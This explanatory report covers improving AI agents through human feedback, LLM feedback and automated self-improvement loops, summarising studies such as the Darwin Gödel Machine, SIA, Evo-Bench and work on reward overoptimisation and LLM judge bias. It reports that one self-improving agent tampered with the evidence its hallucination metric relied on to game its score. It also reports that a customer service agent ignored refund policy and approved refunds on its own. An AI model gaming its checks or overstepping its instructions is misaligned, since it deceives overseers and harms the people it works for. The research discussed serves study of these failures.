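# Improving AI agents with human and LLM feedback, compared with fully automated self-improvement

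## How AI agents are improved, and where people can take part

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over many steps, using software tools and acting on what the tools return. For example, a customer service agent might read a complaint, look up the order, check the delivery record and issue a refund. An agent rarely does its job well at first, so its developers watch it work, judge the results and change something to improve it. People used to do nearly all of this judging and changing, but LLMs can now do much of it, and some agents improve through a repeated cycle that involves no people after the start.

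A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to decide 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent's instruction is "approve fair requests quickly", and staff have time to review 200 of the decisions, or 2 percent. As an example of what can go wrong, IBM's Suja Viswesan described a customer service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, according to the Korean news site DigitalToday's summary of a CNBC report.

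### What can change in an agent

The refund agent's behavior depends on its model's weights and its harness. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that hold what the model has learned. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts (its standing written instructions), the memory it keeps between tasks, the tools it can call, and the control code that decides what happens in which order and when the work stops. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent as A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, which they call the scaffold. They write the scaffold as Σ = (p, m, T, g), for prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An improvement is a lasting change to θ or to any part of Σ. An agent that picks up a useful fact during a conversation and loses it at the end has adapted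 only temporarily, which doesn't count as an improvement.

NVIDIA's *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance* includes a code sample for a support agent that divides the work between a model and ordinary code. The model sorts customers' messages by type, a job the developer describes in one English sentence. Ordinary code, not the model, determines whether an order qualifies for a refund, which it does if the shop has delivered it and no more than 30 days have passed since. A developer can lengthen that period by changing "30" to "60", whereas nobody could find the corresponding number in a model's weights. Written rules can easily go wrong, however. Under this one, a customer whose parcel never arrived does not qualify for a refund, because the order does not count as delivered.

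An agent's memory can change without anyone changing its code. IBM's *ALTK Evolve*, a released tool, searches the records of an agent's finished tasks for general rules, scores each rule for frequency, impact and confidence, and gives the agent the useful ones when a similar task comes up. IBM reports a gain of 8.9 percentage points on AppWorld, a set of realistic multi-step tasks, with the model unchanged.

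Changing the weights takes more time and computing power than changing the harness, and it affects everything the model does. Harness changes are also easier to undo. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that outsiders can inspect and edit a harness, and so can the agent itself. This matters for human involvement because the shop's manager can read a new line in a prompt and refuse it, but she can judge new weights only by running the new model on test cases.

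Most teams with agents in real use don't change the model's weights. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 such teams and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models with no further training. The teams said that training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the provider replaced the model. Harnesses have some of the same problem. Their prompts and tests are developed around one model's behavior, so a newer model can break a working agent.

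### Five roles in the improvement loop

Improving a harness is slow, highly manual work for a developer, according to *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026). The developer modifies the code, runs tests, reads the log of what the agent did, adjusts a prompt or a tool, saves the version and begins again. This cycle is an improvement loop: the agent attempts tasks, the attempts are judged, the agent is changed, and the change is kept or rejected. VeRO gives the same routine to a coding agent, which receives the code of the agent it is improving, a description of the task and a budget of test runs, and continues until the budget runs out.

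The loop contains five roles, whoever fills them.

Someone states the goal in a specification, the written statement of what the agent should do, including its instructions, any tests and the scoring rules. The goal belongs to the task owner, the person or organisation whose purpose the task serves. In the example, the task owner is the shop. A freelancer whom the shop pays to label refund decisions is not the task owner and may have to guess what the shop would want. The task "Approve fair requests quickly" is underspecified because it leaves out information needed to tell good work from bad, such as whether it is fair to refuse a loyal customer who is one day late.

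A person or a program supplies the tasks that the agent attempts. These tasks can be past requests kept on file, new requests as they arrive, or requests that a language model writes.

The attempts then need to be judged. A verifier is an automatic check of success that does not rely on a model's opinion, such as a program's test suite. LLM feedback consists of scores, preferences or written criticism from a language model, and a model that scores an output or picks the better of two is called an LLM judge. Human annotation covers the labels, preferences, corrections, explanations and rules that people supply. For the refund agent, a clock can verify "quickly", but a person or a model has to judge "fair" because no test suite can check it. Pan and colleagues found that this is the usual situation outside programming. Coding agents can compile their work and run tests on it, whereas the developers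 of an insurance agent learned of its errors only later, from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

Proposing changes is a separate job from judging. The changes can come from a developer, a coding agent, or a training algorithm that adjusts the weights towards behaviour with higher scores.

In the last step, a person or a rule accepts the new version or keeps the old one. Careful decisions use a held-out set, which is a group of cases kept out of the loop and used only to test its result. Without one, a new version can be accepted just because the loop fitted it to the cases it used.

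### From human-guided to automated

In automated self-improvement, no person gives feedback or approves changes once the improvement loop has started. A mixed loop uses both LLM feedback and human annotation. Systems range widely between full automation and work by hand, depending on whether people or software fill each role. An early example is EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. It proposed changes automatically, but Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and threw away the unproductive rules.

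Chen and colleagues sort the literature by the role people play in validating changes. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, a person reviews each change. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, an automatic signal drives improvement, while people audit the outcomes and control the release. A closed-loop system has no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey fall in the human-on-the-loop group. Because they take the goal as given, their scheme doesn't cover who sets it or whether it is still the right one.

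Other authors distinguish self-evolving agents by who controls the process. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that decides when to change and what to modify, without human approval at each step, though its designers may set outer limits. This definition excludes InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training relied on people's rankings of its answers.

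A single autonomy label for a whole system can mislead. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model whose developers rated how independently AI had worked on each of 11 kinds of research and development task, on a scale from 1 (AI helps with single steps) to 5 (AI also chooses the objectives). The tasks ranged from level 2 to level 4, and only one of the 99 individual ratings was a 5. These are the developers' opinions of their own project, but the variation is consistent with some roles being easier to hand over than others.

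Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, offer a more exact scale for methods that train the weights, based on the data a method needs from outside:

- Low automation: the method needs tasks together with their correct answers. The shop would hand over last year's requests with decisions that its managers had confirmed.
- Intermediate automation: the method needs the tasks only, and the model works out the answers. The shop would hand over the bare requests.
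- High automation: the method needs neither. The model would invent the customers, their complaints and the decisions it treats as correct.

Of the 48 methods the survey sorts this way, 19 are at the low level, 15 at the intermediate level and 14 at the high level. Yang and colleagues also find that only six methods explicitly depend on a second model, such as a stronger teacher.

A method rated "low automation" on this scale can still run without people. STaR, a 2022 method at the low level, has a model write out its reasoning for each question, keeps the reasoning that led to the stored answer, and trains the model on it. People write the answers beforehand but take no part once the loop is running. The scale therefore measures how much human knowledge goes in at the start, not who approves the changes, and a company could easily put a high-automation method under strict human approval.

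The table lists five kinds of system, from most to least human involvement. People set the goal in all five.

| System | What changes | Source of tasks | Judge | Who or what accepts changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Weights | People | People's rankings, which a reward model extends | Developers |
| Deployed agents with an LLM judge (Pan and colleagues) | Mostly prompts | Daily work | LLM judge, with experts for doubtful cases | Developers |
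| STaR | Weights | Existing questions | Stored answers | Training program |
| ALTK-Evolve | Memory | Daily work | Automatic scores | Software |
| Absolute Zero | Weights | The model itself | Running the code | Training program |

### The refund agent in two loops

Suppose first that the shop chooses an automated loop. The owner writes the four-word instruction and leaves. During the month, 10,000 requests arrive without correct answers attached. An LLM judge reads each request with the agent's decision and scores the decision's fairness from 1 to 10, while a timer records how long the agent took. A coding agent then reviews the lowest-scoring decisions and finds a group of customers whom the agent refused because their parcels never came. It traces the refusals to the eligibility rule and proposes an exception for lost parcels. The software tests the old and new versions on 1,000 requests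 it had set aside. The new version scores higher on fairness and is no slower, so it replaces the old one, and the process repeats the next month.

That is a good result, and it took no staff time, but nobody at the shop has looked at a refund. The judge's prompt only repeated the owner's four words, so the rest of what "fair" meant came from the judge model's training. The same loop could next accept a version that approves every claim under $20 without reading it. That version would be very fast, and the scores would go up if the judge rated leniency towards small claims as fair.

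In a mixed loop, the LLM judge still scores all 10,000 decisions, but it also rates its confidence in each score. The 100 decisions with the lowest confidence go to the shop's reviewers, along with 100 drawn at random from the other 9,900. Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed route their cases this way. The reviewers confirm or overturn each decision and write a line explaining why. If each review takes six minutes, the month's reviewing takes 20 hours, whereas reviewing all 10,000 decisions would take 1,000 hours.

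If the reviewers overturn 10 of the 100 random cases, the true rate among the 9,900 is probably between 5 and 17 percent, or very roughly 500 to 1,700 decisions a month that the reviewers would have made differently. This range is wide, but the automated loop gives the shop no such estimate. The reviewers' explanations go to the coding agent for use in its next proposal, and into the judge's prompt, so the 200 human decisions influence how the judge scores the rest. The shop can also split the approval of changes between software and the owner. Software might accept new prompt wording if the held-out scores improve, while the owner, who pays for the refunds, decides on any change to the eligibility rule.

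### How the methods developed, and what is in use

The mixed loop grew out of work on learning from human preferences. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents for video games and simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. They used the choices to train a reward model, which predicts what a person would prefer, and then trained the agent to obtain high predicted scores. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to written answers in InstructGPT. Later that year Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, then uses such principles to choose the less harmful of two answers. People wrote the principles and still labelled answers for helpfulness, but no longer for harm. From 2023 agents such as Reflexion turned their own errors into written notes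 for the next attempt, and agents that edit their own harness appeared in 2025, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code. Researchers also continued to develop human feedback, for instance in ARIA, an agent that asks a person when it is unsure and stores the answer.

Practice has moved more slowly than research. Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners in 2025. Among those with deployed agents who answered the question on evaluation, 74 percent used human checking, 52 percent used LLM judges and 39 percent used both. Only 9 percent used software that optimises prompts automatically. The percentages are rough because only 31 people answered the evaluation question, many of them probably from the researchers' own networks. But in the interviews, every team that used an LLM judge also used human review, which supports the general picture.

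More recent work suggests that people still prefer human checking. The practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) wanted automated evaluation at scale but still relied mostly on developers' intuition, users' comments and expert assessment. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) draws on two and a half years of data from business agents in production, whose operators repeatedly audited the LLM judges against independent human labels on live traffic.

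Leading coding agents mostly do not adjust their own harness. Wang and Akella (2026), in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, observe that Claude Code and Codex run on settings fixed by their developers, such as when to condense a long working record and how much reasoning effort to spend. Their system, ext, lets the agent write such policies itself, and a verifier proves that each policy obeys the specified rules before it takes effect.

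Automation has gone furthest inside the companies that build the models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. By Anthropic's measure, AI led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. AI systems at these companies also act as judges in training by supplying reward signals. People still set the overall direction and make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. Pistillo and colleagues expect the companies to hand over those roles as well. They regard that prospect as dangerous, but opinion on it is divided. People already review little of the agent activity that may be harmful. Anthropic's automatic monitors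 flag roughly 100,000 records a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them.

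## How agents improve themselves without human feedback

Researchers have built automated loops that train a model on tasks it wrote, let a coding agent rewrite its own harness, or alternate between changing the harness and changing the model's weights. Scores rose in all of them, sometimes by a lot. But people had decided beforehand what would count as a good score, and in stricter tests the gains often failed to carry over to new tasks.

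### Training on self-made tasks

To train an agent by trial and error, developers need many tasks and a reliable way to check each one. Writing both by hand is expensive. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had the model being trained, a small open model called Llama-3.1-8B, write them instead. In its role as challenger, the model explores a set of tools, for example by looking up customers and orders in a shop's database, and then writes a task. In its role as executor, it attempts the tasks, and a training program adjusts its weights according to the results.

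A small model writes many bad tasks. Some are impossible, and some come with a check that accepts wrong work, so training on them would teach the wrong behavior. Each task therefore has four parts:

- an instruction in ordinary language, such as a customer's request to exchange an item
- a checking program, which inspects the agent's answer and the final state of the database and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure
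- an example solution, written as code
- three examples of failed attempts, also written as code

Software runs the checking program on the solution and the failed attempts, and keeps a task only if the program accepts the solution and rejects all three failed attempts. When Zhou and colleagues required only a checking program that runs, 47.7 percent of drafts passed. The share fell to 9.5 percent when they also required a working solution, and to 5.2 percent when they added the failed attempts. At that rate, producing 800 tasks takes about 15,000 drafts.

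The executor then made 12,000 attempts at 800 such tasks. Training minimises L = −E[R · Σ log π(a | h)], where π(a | h) is the probability that the model takes action a after history h, and R is 1 if the checking program passes the whole attempt and 0 if it doesn't. Failed attempts therefore add nothing to the loss, and the model becomes more likely to repeat the actions it took in successful ones.

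On real test tasks from four environments, the average success rate rose from 12.0 to 23.5 percent. The rate rose from 16.2 to 44.9 percent in web browsing, but only from 2.5 to 4.2 percent in airline booking. A model of the same family with about nine times as many weights scored an average of 41.3 percent with no extra training, so training on self-made tasks closed roughly two fifths of the gap between the two models.

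The checking programs seem to matter a lot. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues used an earlier method in which the same model invents instructions from the tools' documentation and then judges its own attempts. That method reached only 12.9 percent, and its airline score fell to zero. The variety of tasks matters too. In the calculation environment, extra attempts at a pool of 200 tasks raised the score on those tasks but slightly lowered it on the real ones. With a pool of 800 tasks, extra attempts raised both scores.

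One of the researchers read 50 attempts for each version of the filter to see what was getting through. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, but it made lenient checks more common, since a program that accepts everything also accepts the solution. Requiring the check to reject failed attempts removed those. The remaining bad tasks had incomplete instructions. One asks the agent to return one of the customer's latest orders without specifying which. The checking program accepts only one particular order, so an agent that picks another fails even though it followed the instructions. The loop had generated these underspecified tasks itself, and running the code could not expose them because the solution and the check both contained the missing detail. Zhou and colleagues left this problem open.

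### Rewriting the harness

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach for practical agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves a coding agent, and since editing an agent's harness is itself a coding job, an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. It works as follows:

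1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
2. The software picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working descendants are less likely, but every agent keeps some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test run and proposes one new feature.
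4. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
6. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the software discards it.

In the last step, an agent enters the archive and can have descendants even if it scores worse than its parent, whereas the usual rule is to keep a change only if it raises the score. This proved useful, because the lineage of the best agent includes two drops below the parent's score, at rounds 4 and 56.

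After 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real repair tasks from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which has coding tasks in several languages. These gains came from ordinary engineering changes, such as letting the best agents replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, or make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best.

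Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent did all the editing, so that the editor itself never improved, scores rose early and then levelled off. When they removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the system made very little progress on SWE-bench, because one poor edit weakened every later version.

The 50.0 percent score comes from the same benchmark that guided the search, so some of it may reflect overfitting to those tasks. Two other tests suggest that much of the gain is real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. When both harnesses ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved one scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench and the original scored 19.0 percent. One run took about two weeks.

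### Changing the harness and weights together

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change the model's weights. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that can change both the weights and the harness. One model writes the first harness from a description of the task. After the agent runs, a second model, the feedback agent, reads the full log of prompts, tool calls and answers. It then chooses whether to rewrite the harness or train the weights, and for training it also picks the method. In the three published experiments, it rewrote the harness until the score stopped improving, then switched to training the weights.

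| Task | First harness | Best after harness changes | Best after weight changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the criminal charge in a Chinese court case (191 options) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a graphics-chip program (running time in microseconds; lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Cleaning up noisy gene-activity data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

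Training the weights improved the results in every case and produced nearly all of the speed-up in the graphics-chip program. However, the 70.1 percent should be discounted because the model wrote classification programs during training and was rewarded for how well they did on the test cases, so those cases were no longer held out. The comparison also favours the combined version, which kept using computing time after the harness-only version had stopped.

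Hebbar and colleagues argue that weight training gives a model knowledge that no change to the harness could supply. Their gene-data result supports this only weakly, because the improvement came from two lines of code that a developer could have put in a harness. Those lines round the estimates to non-negative whole numbers, as counts of molecules must be. The experiment shows only that the feedback agent did not add them while editing the harness.

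They also point out a risk particular to this design, which is that the harness and weights can come to score well together on the verifier but fail when either one changes. This can happen because the harness adapts to whatever the current weights can exploit, the weights are trained on data gathered through a harness that will soon change, and both are optimized against the same fixed verifier.

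### What people supplied

| System | Supplied by people | Produced by the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Challenging Agents | Tools and databases, the four-part task format, real tasks for the final test | Practice tasks, checking programs, new weights |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark tasks with tests, the first agent, the rules for choosing parents | New harness code |
| SIA | Task description, verifier, data with known answers | Harnesses, new weights, choice of training method |

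The online shop from the refund example has few of the things in the middle column. It has a database and can build a first agent, but it lacks a verifier for "fair" and a file of refund decisions that everyone accepts as correct. To use any of these loops, it would first have to write down what fairness requires or leave that judgment to an LLM judge, which makes its own errors. Self-Challenging Agents come closest to doing without a supplied verifier by inventing tasks whose success a program can check. A model can easily write "exchange this order for a larger size" as such a task, but it would struggle to do the same for "decide whether this customer deserves an exception".

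### How well the gains hold up

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later tested harness rewriting under more controlled conditions. It gave nine models the same starting agent and asked each to improve the agent's harness over up to 20 rounds and 48 hours. The model inside the agent stayed the same throughout. The nine models could test their changes on 160 visible tasks, and the final score came from 448 others.

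GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the largest gain, raising the agent's score by 16.6 points, from 29.7 to 46.3. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 16.1 points. A set of harnesses built by people for the same kinds of task scored 47.5, about one point above the best automatic result. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so that difference means little.

Most of the gain came from search tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score from 11.7 to 44.5. The starting agent had only a command line, and the model wrote tools for it to search the web and read pages. Scores on office tasks, which depend on specialised working procedures, rose by only 3.2 points, and the human-built harness still scored higher. On general agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the human-built harness by 3.1 points. These figures probably overstate the gains a typical user would see, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that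 respond to a better harness.

Progress also tended to come early. Several models found a good design in the first rounds and then made it worse, and most stopped before the budget ran out because they proposed invalid code or kept repeating themselves. Still, the two models that Huang and colleagues tried with different budgets both finished with higher scores after 48 hours than after 24. An average score can rise even when performance on some tasks falls. When Qwen3.7-Max rewrote the harness for an agent running on GLM-5.2, the agent's overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but its score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

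A rewritten harness may also score higher simply because the loop has had many tries. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared harness rewriting with a simpler method that used the same computing budget. This method attempts each task five times with the original harness and keeps an attempt that passes the tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it solved 82.0 percent on average across three models. Harness rewriting solved 79.0 percent when any of five attempts could count and 69.7 percent when only one could. The latter is only slightly more than the 67.6 percent solved by a single attempt with the original harness.

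They then evolved harnesses on 45 of the tasks, used 10 to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 percent both before and after. With only 34 tasks, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but a gain as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's would have shown up.

Wang and colleagues got very different results with long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar visual game by playing it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness during play, compared with 43.3 for an agent that only revised its play from one attempt to the next. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive frames of the game. Games give constant, detailed feedback, and the starting agents had plenty of room to improve. But the new harness only had to suit the game at hand, so this result does not show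 that a loop can produce a harness that works well elsewhere.

*Self-Harness* (2026) reports more encouraging results on reuse. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including three on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, the final harness improved scores both on the tasks that guided the edits and on a second set. The largest gain took GLM-5 from 44.4 to 85.0 percent on AppWorld. But the system accepted an edit only if scores fell on neither set. Because the second set helped determine which edits were kept, improvement on it is weaker evidence than improvement on tasks that played no part in the choice.

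*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, may help explain the mixed results. Its benchmark freezes an agent's memories and skills at intervals and tests each version on new cases. Gains on similar cases often shrank when conditions changed. In those experiments, the self-improvement loops had more trouble selecting good changes than proposing them. They produced some versions with large gains on new cases but repeatedly selected others.

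It also matters which model rewrites the harness and which model uses it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried seven models in various pairings of these roles and found that the choice of rewriting model made little difference. On each of three benchmarks, the best and worst rewriting models were at most 3.1 points apart, and on one of them the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, came first. In one case the researchers examined closely, it had written essentially the same procedure as Claude Opus 4.6.

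Which model used the harness made much more difference. On SWE-bench, the middling Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from an improved harness. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 2.6, perhaps because it already solved most of the tasks it could. The weak Qwen3-32B gained just 4.4, although it had the most room to improve. On SkillsBench, it opened the written procedures in only a quarter of its attempts, and when it opened one, it followed it only 14 percent of the time, according to an LLM judge. It also drifted away from the instructions as a task went on. The pattern across models was different on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-235B gained only 1.1 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1.

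In Evo-Bench, by contrast, the final scores depended heavily on the rewriting model, ranging from 35.9 to 46.3. This is probably because those models could write new tools and control code for an agent that had almost none, while the models Lin and colleagues tested could change only prompts, memories and written procedures. For an agent that already has its tools, such as the refund agent, Lin and colleagues' results suggest paying for a better model to decide the refunds before paying for a better one to rewrite the agent's instructions.

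### When each task comes only once

Most of these loops can attempt the same tasks again and compare the scores. An agent in real use often can't retry a task. For example, once the refund agent has sent a customer the money, it can't reverse its decision. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) studied agents that attempt each task only once and have to apply what they learn to later tasks.

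The agents used Agentic Context Engineering, in which a model writes lessons from finished tasks into a playbook that the agent consults later. This suits AppWorld, where tasks resemble one another and use the same interfaces. Hu also gave the model that writes the playbook a lasting memory of its own, but neither of two versions reliably improved on the plain method. With a smaller model, the added memory made the playbook much longer and the results worse. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied set of tasks, even the plain method did not consistently outperform an agent that learned nothing.

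To find out what the failures could have taught the agents, Hu built an automated audit and applied it to 74 tasks that agents often failed. The audit found a problem with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, but a fault in the agent that the evidence supported in only 35. Because it covered only frequently failed tasks, it cannot show how much of Toolathlon is defective. In the other 39 tasks, the agent received a failing mark, but the audit could not establish any mistake for it to correct. Any lesson that a loop learning from scores draws from such a failure is likely to be wrong, and the playbook then applies it to later customers.

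### When the score stands in for the goal

A faulty benchmark can accidentally steer a self-improvement loop in the wrong direction. A loop can also do damage with a fairly good measure, because it searches for whatever raises the score, even if that does nothing for the goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. The researchers needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict its choices. They then selected answers that the proxy scored highly, or trained a model to produce them, and measured how the gold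 score changed.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas describe the gold score R. When the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the formula is

R(d) = d(α − βd).

When reinforcement learning trains the model to obtain high proxy scores, it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on.

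With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under the first formula peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, and by d = 5 it is back to zero, its value before optimisation. Under the second formula, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gradually. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a d of about 2.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 to about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

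Random error in the proxy explains part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points better, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Under that assumption, true quality would still rise, at half the rate of the proxy score. It actually fell, so the proxies must have had larger or more systematic errors, which strong optimisation could find. A refund judge that favours leniency towards small claims has a systematic error of this kind.

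A larger proxy or more comparisons raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not raise it, and had the same effect as stopping early. The problem persists when developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits those methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

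More recent work gives a limit on what a given amount of feedback can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. The second term comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and even the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only about 40 percent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the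 variation in the results.

In an automated loop, M stays fixed if nobody supplies new comparisons. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling on the true gain, though it can still raise the score. These experiments used answers to single requests, so their constants cannot be applied precisely to agents that rewrite their own harness, but the same kind of failure has occurred in those agents.

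Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which a model claims to have used a tool it never ran. They scored each new agent with an automatic measure of these hallucinations. One agent scored very highly without solving the problem, because it had tampered with the evidence the measure relied on so that the false claims were no longer detected. The archive records every edit, so a person reading the code can find a change like this, but the automated loop relied on the score, which ranked this agent among the best.

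## What language models and people each notice in an agent's work

When no test suite can separate good work from bad, an improvement loop has to rely on the judgment of language models or people. Models can read every case at little cost, but they tend to miss the same faults as the agents they judge. People can report information that no model could have had, but they also make errors, some of which are hard to see in the data they leave behind.

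### When checking is easier than producing

A model can learn from its own assessments of its work. The usual explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking that 89 × 97 works is quick. A model that writes several answers and can pick out the better ones can train on those.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement. Let f be the model that produces answers and g the model that checks them. J(f) is the average true quality of f's answers, such as the share that are correct. The checker gives each answer a score, û_g, and a function w turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for an answer to keep and 0 for one to discard. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that comes from this filtering:

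gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f),

where f[w(û_g)] stands for f's answers after weighting. When one model does both jobs, the gap measures how much it can gain from its own judgment.

Suppose the refund agent decides the same request ten times and gets it right six times. If the judge keeps five of those decisions and four are right, quality rises from 60 to 80 percent and the gap is 20 points. A judge that picked at random would have a gap of zero on average, and one that favoured wrong decisions would have a negative gap. An agent that is already right 99 percent of the time can gain one point at most, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the largest gap possible. In the refund example, it is 20/40, or one half. Training on the kept decisions raises quality by about the size of the gap, depending on how closely the trained agent reproduces those decisions.

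Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers to each question. On school mathematics, medium and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned before scoring an answer. The smallest models had no gap, although they answered some questions correctly. The relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the model. The gap was wider when a stronger model checked the answers, and narrower when a stronger model produced them, because its errors were harder to spot.

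On trivia questions, the gap almost disappeared. Qwen2-72B answered 41 percent of 3,610 questions correctly, but filtering its own answers added less than half a point, since a model can't verify a fact it never learned. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than solving one, yet only the largest of the four Qwen2 models benefited from filtering its own solutions. It solved 9 percent of small puzzles without filtering, and filtering added 17 points. The other three gained nothing, presumably because they couldn't check grids reliably.

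Two or three rounds of training on self-selected answers also shrank the gap to nearly zero for models of every size tested. The answers became less varied, and on some questions the models converged on a wrong one.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones can check far more. But a more capable model can still lack the information it needs, which was the problem with trivia. If the refund agent never receives the courier's records, a judge that reads the same input can't tell that the parcel is lost. Judging whether a refund is fair may pose a similar problem, because it takes much the same knowledge of what the shop wants as deciding on the refund does.

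### What sways an LLM judge

Developers often use a separate model as the judge, which may know more than the agent but has its own biases. Early studies found that LLM judges favoured answers because of their position in the prompt, their length, or because the judge had written them. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated a set of bias tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Each judge compared two answers, one known to be better, and then compared them again after a change that should have made no difference.

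Judges sometimes change their verdict when they receive the same prompt twice, so the researchers corrected for this by measuring E = CR − RR. CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated, and RR is the share that stay the same after the change. If a judge keeps 97 of 100 verdicts on repetition but only 67 after the change, E is 30 per 100. The table gives E for six of the tests.

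| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o (2024) | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 and 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 and 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer with extra words | 16 and 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer with extra words | 7 and 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 and 14 | 26 to 35 |
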